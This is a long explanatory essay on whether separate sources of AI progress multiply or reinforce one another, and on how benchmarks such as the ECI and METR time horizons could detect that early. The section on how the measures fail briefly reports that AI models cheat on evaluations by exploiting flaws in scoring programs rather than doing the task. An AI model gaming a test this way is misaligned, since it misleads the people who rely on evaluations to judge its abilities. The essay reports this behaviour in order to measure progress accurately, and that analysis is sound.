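# Do separate routes to more capable AI multiply one another, and how could we tell early?

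## What it means for routes to better AI to compound

AI systems have become more capable for several reasons at once. A developer that releases a better language model has usually bought more chips, found a more efficient way to train, cleaned up its training text and let the finished model work longer on each question, all within a year or so. Forecasters estimate how fast each source of progress grows, then combine the estimates into a single prediction. The gains may simply multiply, but they may also strengthen or weaken one another's effects, and progress on one may speed up progress on the others. Two forecasters who agree on every separate growth rate can still make very different predictions if they disagree about how the gains combine.

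The most familiar route is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows as chips improve and developers spend more on them. Better training algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Better data has a similar effect, because a model learns more from carefully filtered or purpose-made text than from raw web pages. Another route is a better architecture, which is the design of the network itself. Today's language models use the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. A finished model can also use more computation when it answers, by reasoning at length or by producing several solutions and choosing among them. Finally, researchers now use AI systems to write code and analyse experiments for building new ones.

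These routes overlap. An author at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues in its newsletter that much of what researchers have published as algorithmic progress may come from better data, and prefers the term "software progress" for the two together. A forecaster who multiplies a published "algorithmic" rate by a separate rate for data may be counting improvements in data twice.

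### The four pathways in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, divide the same territory differently. Their starting point is AGI, artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a system roughly as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks. Their end point is ASI, artificial superintelligence, which would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They describe four pathways between the two:

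- scaling, meaning more compute, larger models and more data
- paradigm shifts, such as new architectures or new ways of training
- groups of agents, in which many AI systems divide up work and achieve more together than any one of them could
- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI

Most of the six routes fit in this list. Groups of agents fit less neatly. Their closest match is computation at answer time, since running a thousand copies on a problem is one way to use more computation on it. Recursive improvement is also awkward to place because it is more a claim about how fast scaling and new paradigms advance than a separate source of capability. A list that includes it as one of four pathways therefore already has some feedback built in.

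Genewein and colleagues argue that the pathways do not block one another, that progress will probably occur on several in parallel, and that improvements on one "may boost progress on other pathways". They call the result a compounding effect. In one mechanism they describe, a model that reasons for longer at answer time produces better outputs, and the next model can train on those outputs. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, trained itself to superhuman play in roughly this way.

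These are reasons to expect a boost, but they don't show how large it would be. The report asserts that the routes boost one another without providing an experiment or fitted model to show how much a gain on scaling, say, speeds up the search for a new paradigm. It acknowledges that only scaling has a historical record that a forecaster can fit, and it lists the measurement of each recursive mechanism among its open research questions. But the report also suggests that researchers may pursue new paradigms more intensely if scaling hits a ceiling. In that case, a slowdown on one route would speed up another, which makes the two routes look like substitutes.

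### Effective compute

Where *From AGI to ASI* does put numbers on a combination of routes, it uses a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a new training method reaches any given level of performance with a third of the operations the old method needed. A developer that uses the new method with 10²⁴ operations then gets the performance that used to take 3 × 10²⁴. Its effective compute has tripled without any extra chips.

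Genewein and colleagues estimate growth in effective compute from three annual factors. Hardware improvements give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times. Together these make 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, which is close to the fourfold annual growth that the report gives for the largest training runs. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and the full product is

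1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The paper rounds this down to 10 as a conservative figure and warns that the uncertainty in each factor carries through to the product. The rounding makes little difference over one year, but over ten years an annual factor of 10 gives a 10-billion-fold increase, while 11.25 gives about a 32-billion-fold increase.

The product, 11.25, covers only the familiar routes. It leaves out two of the six, computation at answer time and AI help with research, which are the ones people most often have in mind when they talk about progress speeding up further progress.

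Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this kind of calculation in 2024 as "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He put growth at about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.16, and two of them multiply to 10, the same annual total that the DeepMind paper later reached. For the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, his best guess was about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times. Steady growth at his trend rates would have given four, so his guess assumed that something would grow faster than the trend.

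In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner left a third category, "unhobbling", out of the sum. It covers techniques that release abilities a model already has, such as prompting it to reason step by step or giving it tools. He judged these gains to be at least roughly as large as those from the other two categories, but hard to put on the same scale.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts the benefit of such techniques into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to deliver the same benefit. The calculation has four steps.

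1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and record its score without the technique.
2. Record the score of a model trained with the same C when it uses the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the technique lifts a model to the score of an unassisted model with five times the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

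The unit is useful but easy to over-interpret. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on human preferences and examples of people following instructions was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute on instruction following, but nothing on many other language benchmarks. A calculator helps with sums, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. They also calculated each gain only at the model size used in the original research. The estimates therefore don't show whether a gain would hold for a model a hundred times larger, which is central to whether routes compound.

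### Three claims inside one word

This literature uses "compound" for three different claims, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two. When Genewein and colleagues explain the figure of 11.25, they write that the three effects compound, meaning that the factors are multiplied together. When they write that the four pathways compound, they mean that progress on one speeds up progress on another. Davidson and colleagues use the word to say that post-training techniques and scaling might strengthen each other's effects "in nontrivial ways".

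All three are easier to compare from the same starting rates. In this example, physical compute grows 3.75-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year.

**Multiplying** means that each gain has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. A threefold improvement in algorithms is worth a factor of three to a developer with a small cluster and to one with an enormous cluster. After t years effective compute has grown by

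(3.75 × 3)ᵗ = 11.25ᵗ

which comes to 1,424 after three years. That is a great deal of growth, and none of it is acceleration. The factor in the third year is 11.25, exactly as it was in the first. Mathematicians call this exponential growth, and on a chart with a logarithmic scale it makes a straight line. Adding more routes does not change the shape. If some further route contributed a steady doubling every year, the line would rise by a factor of 22.5 a year and would still be straight. To bend it, at least one of the factors has to grow from year to year.

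If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then a tenfold rise in effective compute every year improves AI by the same amount each year, rather than making it ten times as capable.

**Interaction** means that the joint gain differs from the product of the separate gains:

joint gain = gain from compute × gain from algorithms × I

The gains multiply when I equals 1, reinforce each other when I is above 1, and interfere with each other when I is below 1. If I is 1.2 every year, the annual growth factor is 13.5 and the three-year factor is 2,460. If I is 0.8, those factors are 9 and 729.

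Some evidence suggests that I is not always 1. Davidson and colleagues note that prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, reports the same pattern for certain other post-training techniques. For architecture, Epoch AI cites small-scale experiments in which replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer was equivalent to multiplying compute by 6.3 at 10¹⁵ training operations and by 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the gains from architecture and compute simply multiplied, the two factors would be equal.

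**Feedback** concerns speed. A gain on one route raises the later rate of progress on that route or on another. As an example, let algorithmic research run 10% faster for every tenfold increase in effective compute that developers have already achieved, perhaps because better AI systems help the researchers. Writing E for the growth in effective compute so far, the factor for algorithms in the following year is

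3^(1 + 0.1 × log₁₀ E)

In the first year, E is 1, its logarithm is 0, and algorithms improve by the usual factor of 3. By the start of the second year, E is 11.25, and the factor for algorithms rises to about 3.37, then to about 3.80 in the third year. Physical compute grows by a factor of 3.75 every year.

| Claim | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 11.25× | 11.25× | 11.25× | 1,424× |
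| Interaction (I = 1.2) | 13.5× | 13.5× | 13.5× | 2,460× |
| Feedback (10% faster per tenfold gain) | 11.25× | 12.6× | 14.3× | 2,024× |

The values 1.2 and 10% are illustrations, not estimates. In this example, interaction produces a larger total than feedback over three years, even though it involves no acceleration. Plain multiplying would also give 2,460 if we assumed that algorithms improve 3.6 times a year instead of 3. Published estimates of the algorithmic factor differ by much more than that. So a large total, or one larger than someone predicted, is weak evidence for any of the three claims.

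The year-by-year factors are more informative, because they rise only in the feedback row. But a rising factor doesn't prove there is feedback, because an interaction that strengthens as models get larger or a burst of investment can also cause it.

The effect of feedback is easier to isolate if we assume that physical compute stops growing. If the routes only multiply, better algorithms still triple effective compute each year, for a 27-fold increase after three years. In the feedback example, the annual factors are 3.00, 3.16 and 3.34, for a total increase of about 32-fold. The difference is small at first, but growth keeps accelerating even though physical compute is flat. The example overstates the effect of feedback because it ignores that research tends to get harder as a field matures. Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends on whether feedback is stronger than that tendency.

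Some forecasts go further and predict hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises so steeply with the growing quantity that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth requires feedback, but feedback does not guarantee it. The example here grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues themselves treat sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption, since frictions in finite systems usually flatten the curve into an S-shape long before that date.

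### Elasticity, and the order of the tests

Elasticity, a measure from economics, makes these distinctions easier to test. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory gets 1% more chips, keeps the same staff and produces 0.5% more research, the elasticity of research with respect to chips is 0.5. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5 for larger increases, doubling the chips would produce 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much research.

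When compute and algorithms multiply, effective compute grows in proportion to physical compute (an elasticity of 1), however good the algorithms are. In the transformer experiments, physical compute rose thirtyfold between the two scales, while effective compute, measured by the operations an LSTM would have needed, rose about 124-fold. That implies an elasticity of roughly 1.4, but the estimate comes from two points at a scale far below that of any commercial model.

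Feedback also has an elasticity, which Epoch AI describes as the returns to software research, r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. In the models researchers usually use, a loop of AI-driven research can keep accelerating on its own if r exceeds 1, but not otherwise.

The definitions also suggest an order of work. A forecaster first has to choose a measure and estimate each route in it, because a 20% error in one growth rate is indistinguishable from an interaction of 1.2. Researchers can then test pairs of routes by changing each one separately, then both together, and comparing the joint gain with the product of the separate gains. A test for feedback has to wait for those results, because an interaction that strengthens with scale can produce the same upward bend as feedback. Signals from inside AI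 developers, such as how much faster their researchers work with AI, may well arrive before any of this work is finished. They are worth watching from the start, but faster researchers are evidence of feedback only if the routes then speed up.

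## Choosing a measure and writing down what would count

Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of the questions on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Retraining it with a better algorithm raises the score to 60%, and so does keeping the old algorithm and using more compute. Making both changes raises the score to 77.1%.

Whether these two gains interact depends on the scale. Each change alone adds 20 percentage points, so adding them up predicts 80%, and the joint result falls 2.9 points short. On this scale the better algorithm seems to be worth less to a developer that already has more compute. The shortfall disappears if we use odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 40% means odds of 0.667, 60% means 1.5, and 77.1% means 3.375. Each change alone multiplies the odds by 2.25, and

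0.667 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 3.375

so the gains multiply exactly. Counting errors gives yet another answer. Each change alone cuts the error rate from 60% to 40%, which is two-thirds of its old level. Two such cuts would leave 26.7%, but the actual error rate is 22.9%, so the changes appear to reinforce each other.

| Scale | Start | Either change alone | Prediction for both | Result | Apparent interaction |
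|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | +20 | 80 | 77.1 | Negative |
| Odds | 0.667 | × 2.25 | 3.375 | 3.375 | None |
| Error rate | 60% | × 0.667 | 26.7% | 22.9% | Positive |

More careful testing would not settle the matter, because all three rows describe the same four results. As long as the two changes together beat either one alone, a researcher can always choose a scale on which the gains are additive. Some interactions remain whatever the scale. If the new algorithm raised scores when compute was plentiful but lowered them when it was scarce, no change of scale that keeps better results above worse ones could remove the interaction.

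In *General capability*, an essay on the units of AI progress, Lewis (2026) applies the same reasoning to a maths test. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better, or to call them 2.25 times better because their odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times as high. Lewis concludes that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps always mean equal improvements.

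That is a good reason not to read the size of an improvement off a chart, but we can test for interaction without relying on the chart's scale. Suppose the extra compute in the example was a fivefold increase. The better algorithm reached the same 60%, so its compute-equivalent gain is also 5. The gains multiply if the old algorithm needs 5 × 5 = 25 times the original compute to reach 77.1%. If it needs only 20 times, the interaction factor I is 0.8, and if it needs 30 times, I is 1.2. The test only requires finding two set-ups with equal scores, and set-ups with equal percentage scores also have equal odds and error rates. However, it requires extra training runs at the experiment's highest compute levels, and the result can differ between benchmarks.

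### How the main measures work

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave the correct piece a probability of 1 in 20, the loss on that piece is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. At 1 in 10, it is about 2.3. Even a tiny training run produces an average loss, which makes the measure convenient for experiments that vary one thing at a time. As compute grows steadily, the loss falls in ever smaller steps towards a floor above zero, because nobody could predict text perfectly. Losses are comparable only on the same text, and they miss most of what a model gains from tools or from reasoning at answer time. Lewis likens loss to human reaction time, which is easy to measure precisely but only loosely related to intelligence.

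Researchers can convert loss into compute-equivalents by measuring how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed loss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 2.5 times a year. Steady progress on this measure means improving by the same factor every year.

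The conversion is harder for broader capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Their estimates of k from three families of Meta's Llama models range from 0.12 to 0.20. On their scale, GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.2 units apart. That gap is worth 5.3 times as much compute with the lowest k, but only 2.7 times with the highest. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm adds the same amount to b at every scale, because Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test the alternative. In other words, it assumes that algorithms and compute don't interact, so nobody can use effective-compute figures from such a fit to test whether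 they do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It exists because, as Epoch AI notes, a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, all at once:

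expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor, which is about 1.08 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, and about 1.23 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Steady progress appears as a straight line when ECI is plotted over time.

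If the benchmark in the opening example had WeirdML's slope, each change would be worth about 10 ECI points and both together about 20. The gains add up exactly, but only because the formula works in odds. Ho and colleagues also tried a rule in which scores rise in a straight line with capability until they hit 0% or 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in 1,324 benchmark scores, against 86.4% for the curve, which is too close to show which rule is right. Under the straight-line rule, the joint gain in the example again falls short of the sum of the separate gains. Lewis accepts that the choice of rule makes little difference to the broad picture, since the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. The choice matters more for a test of interaction, which may depend on a difference of a few points.

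METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress in human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

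Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, a model would complete about 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. The two hours are the time a person would need, and models usually finish much faster.

The main reason to use the horizon is that hours are easier to interpret than index points. But these hours measure how long someone new to the project takes to finish a self-contained task with a clear success criterion. METR warns that most real jobs are messier.

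### What steady progress looks like

The ECI and the time horizon can give opposite impressions of the same progress. Suppose the ECI rises 15 points a year while the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon then doubles three times a year, so each doubling corresponds to 5 ECI points. Epoch AI gives roughly the same conversion for the time when it launched the index. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

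Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points (6.5 × 2.303). If better algorithms count in the same way as more compute, the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues assume would produce the trend of 15 points a year. The table's starting values of 140 points and one hour are arbitrary.

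| Month | Effective compute | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 140 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2.2× | 145 | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4.6× | 150 | 4 hours |
| 12 | 10× | 155 | 8 hours |
| 24 | 100× | 170 | 64 hours |

Acceleration means that the ECI line bends upwards or the doubling time gets shorter. Neither happens here, even though the horizon grows by one hour in the first four months and by 32 hours in the last four.

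Lewis gives a real example of how misleading measuring progress in hours can be. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. That update added more minutes than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was 1.3 doublings, or about 6.5 ECI points at the rate used here.

He also points out that the two formulas are nearly the same: METR's uses the logarithm of the horizon where Epoch's uses capability. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods. If one trend bends and the other doesn't, the first thing to check is whether 5 points still correspond to a doubling.

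The strength of a feedback loop depends less on the scale. At the rates above, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises e^ECI, the version of the index that Cunningham and colleagues use, by about 6.5%, but raises the time horizon by only 0.9%. Suppose a 1% rise in e^ECI produces 0.1% more research. A 1% rise in the horizon is a larger step in capability, so it must produce about 0.72% more. On either scale, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to 0.65% more research. Cunningham and colleagues note more generally that the choice of scale changes each elasticity but not their product around the loop.

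### How the measures fail

Saturation can look like an interaction. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer key, so even a perfect model scores 95%. Two improvements that each lift a model from 85% to 92% can't together lift it much above 95%, however well they combine.

The time horizon has a similar problem at its upper end. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning on the same day as a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Even well below that limit, a few tasks can greatly affect the measurement. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, METR's data had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the best models stood in 2025.

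METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates how much several modelling choices change the time horizon. We can express each change as months of progress, again assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 either way | 4 |
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 |
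| Other reasonable curves (recent models) | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 |
| Correcting a fitting mistake in March 2026 (recent models) | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1.3 |

The fitting mistake tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made progress look faster than it was. An error that affected every model equally would have shifted the whole trend without changing its slope.

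Changing the test set can have the same effect. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), so a trend that joins old estimates to new ones partly reflects the change of test. ECI scores also change, because Epoch refits all of them when it adds models or benchmarks. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and argues that this could make steady progress look like acceleration.

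Scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, complicates comparisons between models. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each new model, and adjusts the scaffold if the model fails for spurious reasons. This measures each model's abilities more fairly, but a rise in the horizon can then come from better scaffolds as well as better models. Many of the scores behind the ECI come from outside sources that used different scaffolds.

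Models also cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of completing the task. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. Undetected cheating can hide an interaction. If the model with both improvements in the opening example got 5 of its 77.1 points by cheating, its score without cheating is 72.1% and its odds are 2.58 instead of 3.375. The interaction is then 0.77, although the uncorrected score indicated exact multiplication.

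Developers can inflate a model's scores by training it with particular benchmarks in mind, even if the model doesn't cheat. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results developers publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published ones, roughly a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The statement to write in advance

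Many choices of scale, models and starting date are defensible, so a researcher who looks at the data first can usually find a combination that supports either answer. Researchers can prevent this by writing down, before they look, the measure, the comparison period, the result they would expect without compounding, and how large a departure from that result would count as evidence for compounding.

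For a test of two routes, the expected result is the product of the separate gains. For the overall trend, it should be a formula and not a fixed number, because growth in compute can change for reasons that have nothing to do with compounding. At 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the formula is

expected rise in the ECI = 15 × log₁₀(growth in effective compute)

Tenfold growth each year gives 30 points over two years. If physical compute grew 7.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, and algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, the formula would give about 41 points without any compounding.

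To count, a departure from the trend has to be larger than the error in the measure. Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, and the estimated rate of progress mostly stayed within about 20% of the central value. For a trend of 15 points a year, that is a range of 12 to 18.

The period has to be long enough for a real departure from the trend to fall outside that range. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, there will be 3.4 doublings after a year instead of the 3 expected at a constant pace. That is about 17 ECI points instead of 15, which is well within the error. After two years there will be 8.7 doublings instead of 6, or about 43 points instead of 30. The range by then is 24 to 36, so this acceleration would be detectable after two years but not after one.

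A threshold also needs a false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues looked for a point at which the rate of progress at least doubled. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method reported one 38% of the time on average. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. On real data they found a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the threshold. Without a threshold, they could easily have described this as an acceleration.

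The template below has one column for each kind of test. The numbers are examples, and the threshold for the two-route test assumes that repeated runs vary by less than 25%.

| Entry | Two routes | Overall trend |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Compute needed to reach the same loss on a fixed text | Highest ECI so far, with all models in one fit; a fixed rule for scaffolds; cheating counts as failure |
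| Prediction without compounding | 5 × 5 = 25 times the compute | 15 × log₁₀(growth in effective compute), or 30 points at tenfold annual growth |
| Departure that would count | Below 20 or above 31 times | More than 20% from the prediction, so below 24 or above 36 points |
| Comparison period | No calendar period; state the range of compute | 24 months from a named date |

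## Measuring each route on its own

Training compute is the easiest route to measure, because people can count the chips and measure their speed and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found growth of 4 to 5 times a year with each of four ways of choosing which models to include.

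Two other figures on the dashboard provide a rough check. The cost of training a frontier model grows about 3.5 times a year, and a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Their product is 5.2, close to the 5 that Epoch AI gets from the models themselves. The agreement is partly luck, since the chip figure covers only 2023 to 2025.

Epoch AI gets that chip figure by dividing the total computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted dollars buyers spent on them. The 90% confidence interval is 1.36 to 1.66 times a year. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The calculation uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real training runs don't reach.

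The same sales data show spending on chips for all purposes, including answering users' questions. The quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, so annual growth fell from about 3.1-fold to 1.6-fold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs keep growing 5-fold a year, they'll have to use a larger share of the world's chips each year or run for longer. Neither can continue indefinitely, so growth in training compute is likely to slow at some point for reasons unrelated to compounding.

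Epoch AI estimates that datasets for language models have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year since 2010, but it gives no uncertainty range. Growth may have been slower recently. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 370 billion pieces of text in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, which is growth by a factor of 2.5 a year. Supply may also come to limit growth. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) projects that developers will use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

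Multiplying growth in dataset size by growth in compute would count the extra text twice, because training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text. Only an improvement in data quality is a separate gain.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 4–5× in earlier estimates |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× | None given |
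| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× (90%) |
| Training dataset, language models | 3.7× | None given |

The dashboard mentions software efficiency as a driver of progress but gives no growth rate for it.

### Efficiency as the part that compute does not explain

Researchers can't count progress in algorithms as they can count chips, so they estimate it much as economists estimate productivity. An economist measures how fast output grew, subtracts the growth that extra workers and machines would account for, and calls the remainder productivity growth. This remainder includes better technology and management, but also any error in measuring the workers and machines. In AI, capability takes the place of output, and training compute takes the place of workers and machines.

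Ho and colleagues apply this method with their straight-line formula, in which k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the algorithms:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

They estimate k from the three Llama families, each of which has four models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same algorithms and data. The average k is 0.168. They then use this value to calculate b for each frontier model and measure how fast b rises over time.

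A simplified version shows how the residual works. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's earlier range. Then

explained by compute = 0.168 × ln 4.5 = 0.25

left over = 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30

efficiency gain = e^(0.30 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The third line converts the leftover capability into the extra compute that would have produced it. Ho and colleagues also get about 6, meaning that each year developers need about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

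The answer depends heavily on k. The table repeats the calculation with other values of k from the same paper, and the results are close to the paper's own.

| Source of k | k | Explained by compute | Left over | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22× |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5.9× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5× |
| All models together | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.7× |

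The rise in capability and the growth in compute are the same in every row. With a lower k, compute explains less of the rise, and each unit of the remainder would take more compute to match, so the efficiency gain increases steeply. When Ho and colleagues include statistical error within each family, their range for the gain is a factor of 1 to 50 a year. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

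The last row uses far more data but is biased. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the algorithmic progress to compute. That makes the estimated k too high and the estimated efficiency gain too low.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

Many forecasts use a figure of 3, which comes from an earlier team that Anson Ho also led. In 2024, that team estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI gives the 95% interval, recalculated on updated data, as 1.5 to 64. The study covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It also measured performance by how well models predict text, and better training data improves those scores less than it improves scores on tests of knowledge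 and reasoning. For both reasons, the estimate leaves out gains that the benchmark-based estimates capture.

The 2024 study also assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any one time. Some are ahead of others, and if the leaders also use more compute, the statistical model can attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting for this could change the estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Ho has called the criticism potentially devastating for his own paper.

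The highest estimates instead measure how quickly developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, measures this using models released from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, picked out the models that had reached each capability level with less compute than any model before them, then fitted a line to show how fast the compute requirement fell.

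The median improvement across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the higher levels is about 60-fold. Scher favored those levels partly because developers have mostly stopped building and testing weak models. Each line rests on only a few models, and one line implies a 30,000-fold improvement per year. Scher forecast a 20-fold improvement for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark-index paper, replied that results so widely spread were unreliable, though he agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catching up.

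Catching up is probably easier than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can often train on the leader's outputs. Neither advantage shows anyone how to go further than the leader. A forecaster who multiplies 16 or 60 by growth in frontier compute is therefore assuming that frontier developers get gains that may be available only to followers.

| Estimate | Central value per year | Range | What it measures |
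|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's earlier team, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pre-training, by text prediction |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Frontier capability on many benchmarks |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around a forecast of 20× | Catching up with earlier models |
| Ho's personal guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including later stages |

The personal guess comes from Ho's February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, where he said it might change with what he'd had for breakfast. The guess is still the most recent overall estimate in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject.

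A fourth source gives a figure near the low end, but it measures the cost of running a finished model, not of training one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about a threefold annual gain to algorithms after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. Running costs can fall quickly even if training a frontier model becomes no more efficient, so this result doesn't confirm the low end.

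### Shifting the line or steepening it

The calculation by Ho and colleagues keeps k fixed and attributes all algorithmic progress to b. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, a better algorithm then moves the whole line up without changing its slope, and saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But some algorithms may raise k, which makes the line steeper. Their benefit would grow with compute, so the two routes would interact.

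An innovation might raise k from 0.16 to 0.20 but make no difference to capability at 10²¹ training operations. With F operations, it would raise capability by 0.04 × ln(F / 10²¹), and the old algorithm would need (F / 10²¹)^0.25 times as much compute to match it. The table compares this innovation with one that shifts the line by a constant factor of 10.

| Training operations | Gain if the line shifts | Gain if the line steepens |
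|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 10× | 1× |
| 10²³ | 10× | 3.2× |
| 10²⁵ | 10× | 10× |
| 10²⁶ | 10× | 18× |

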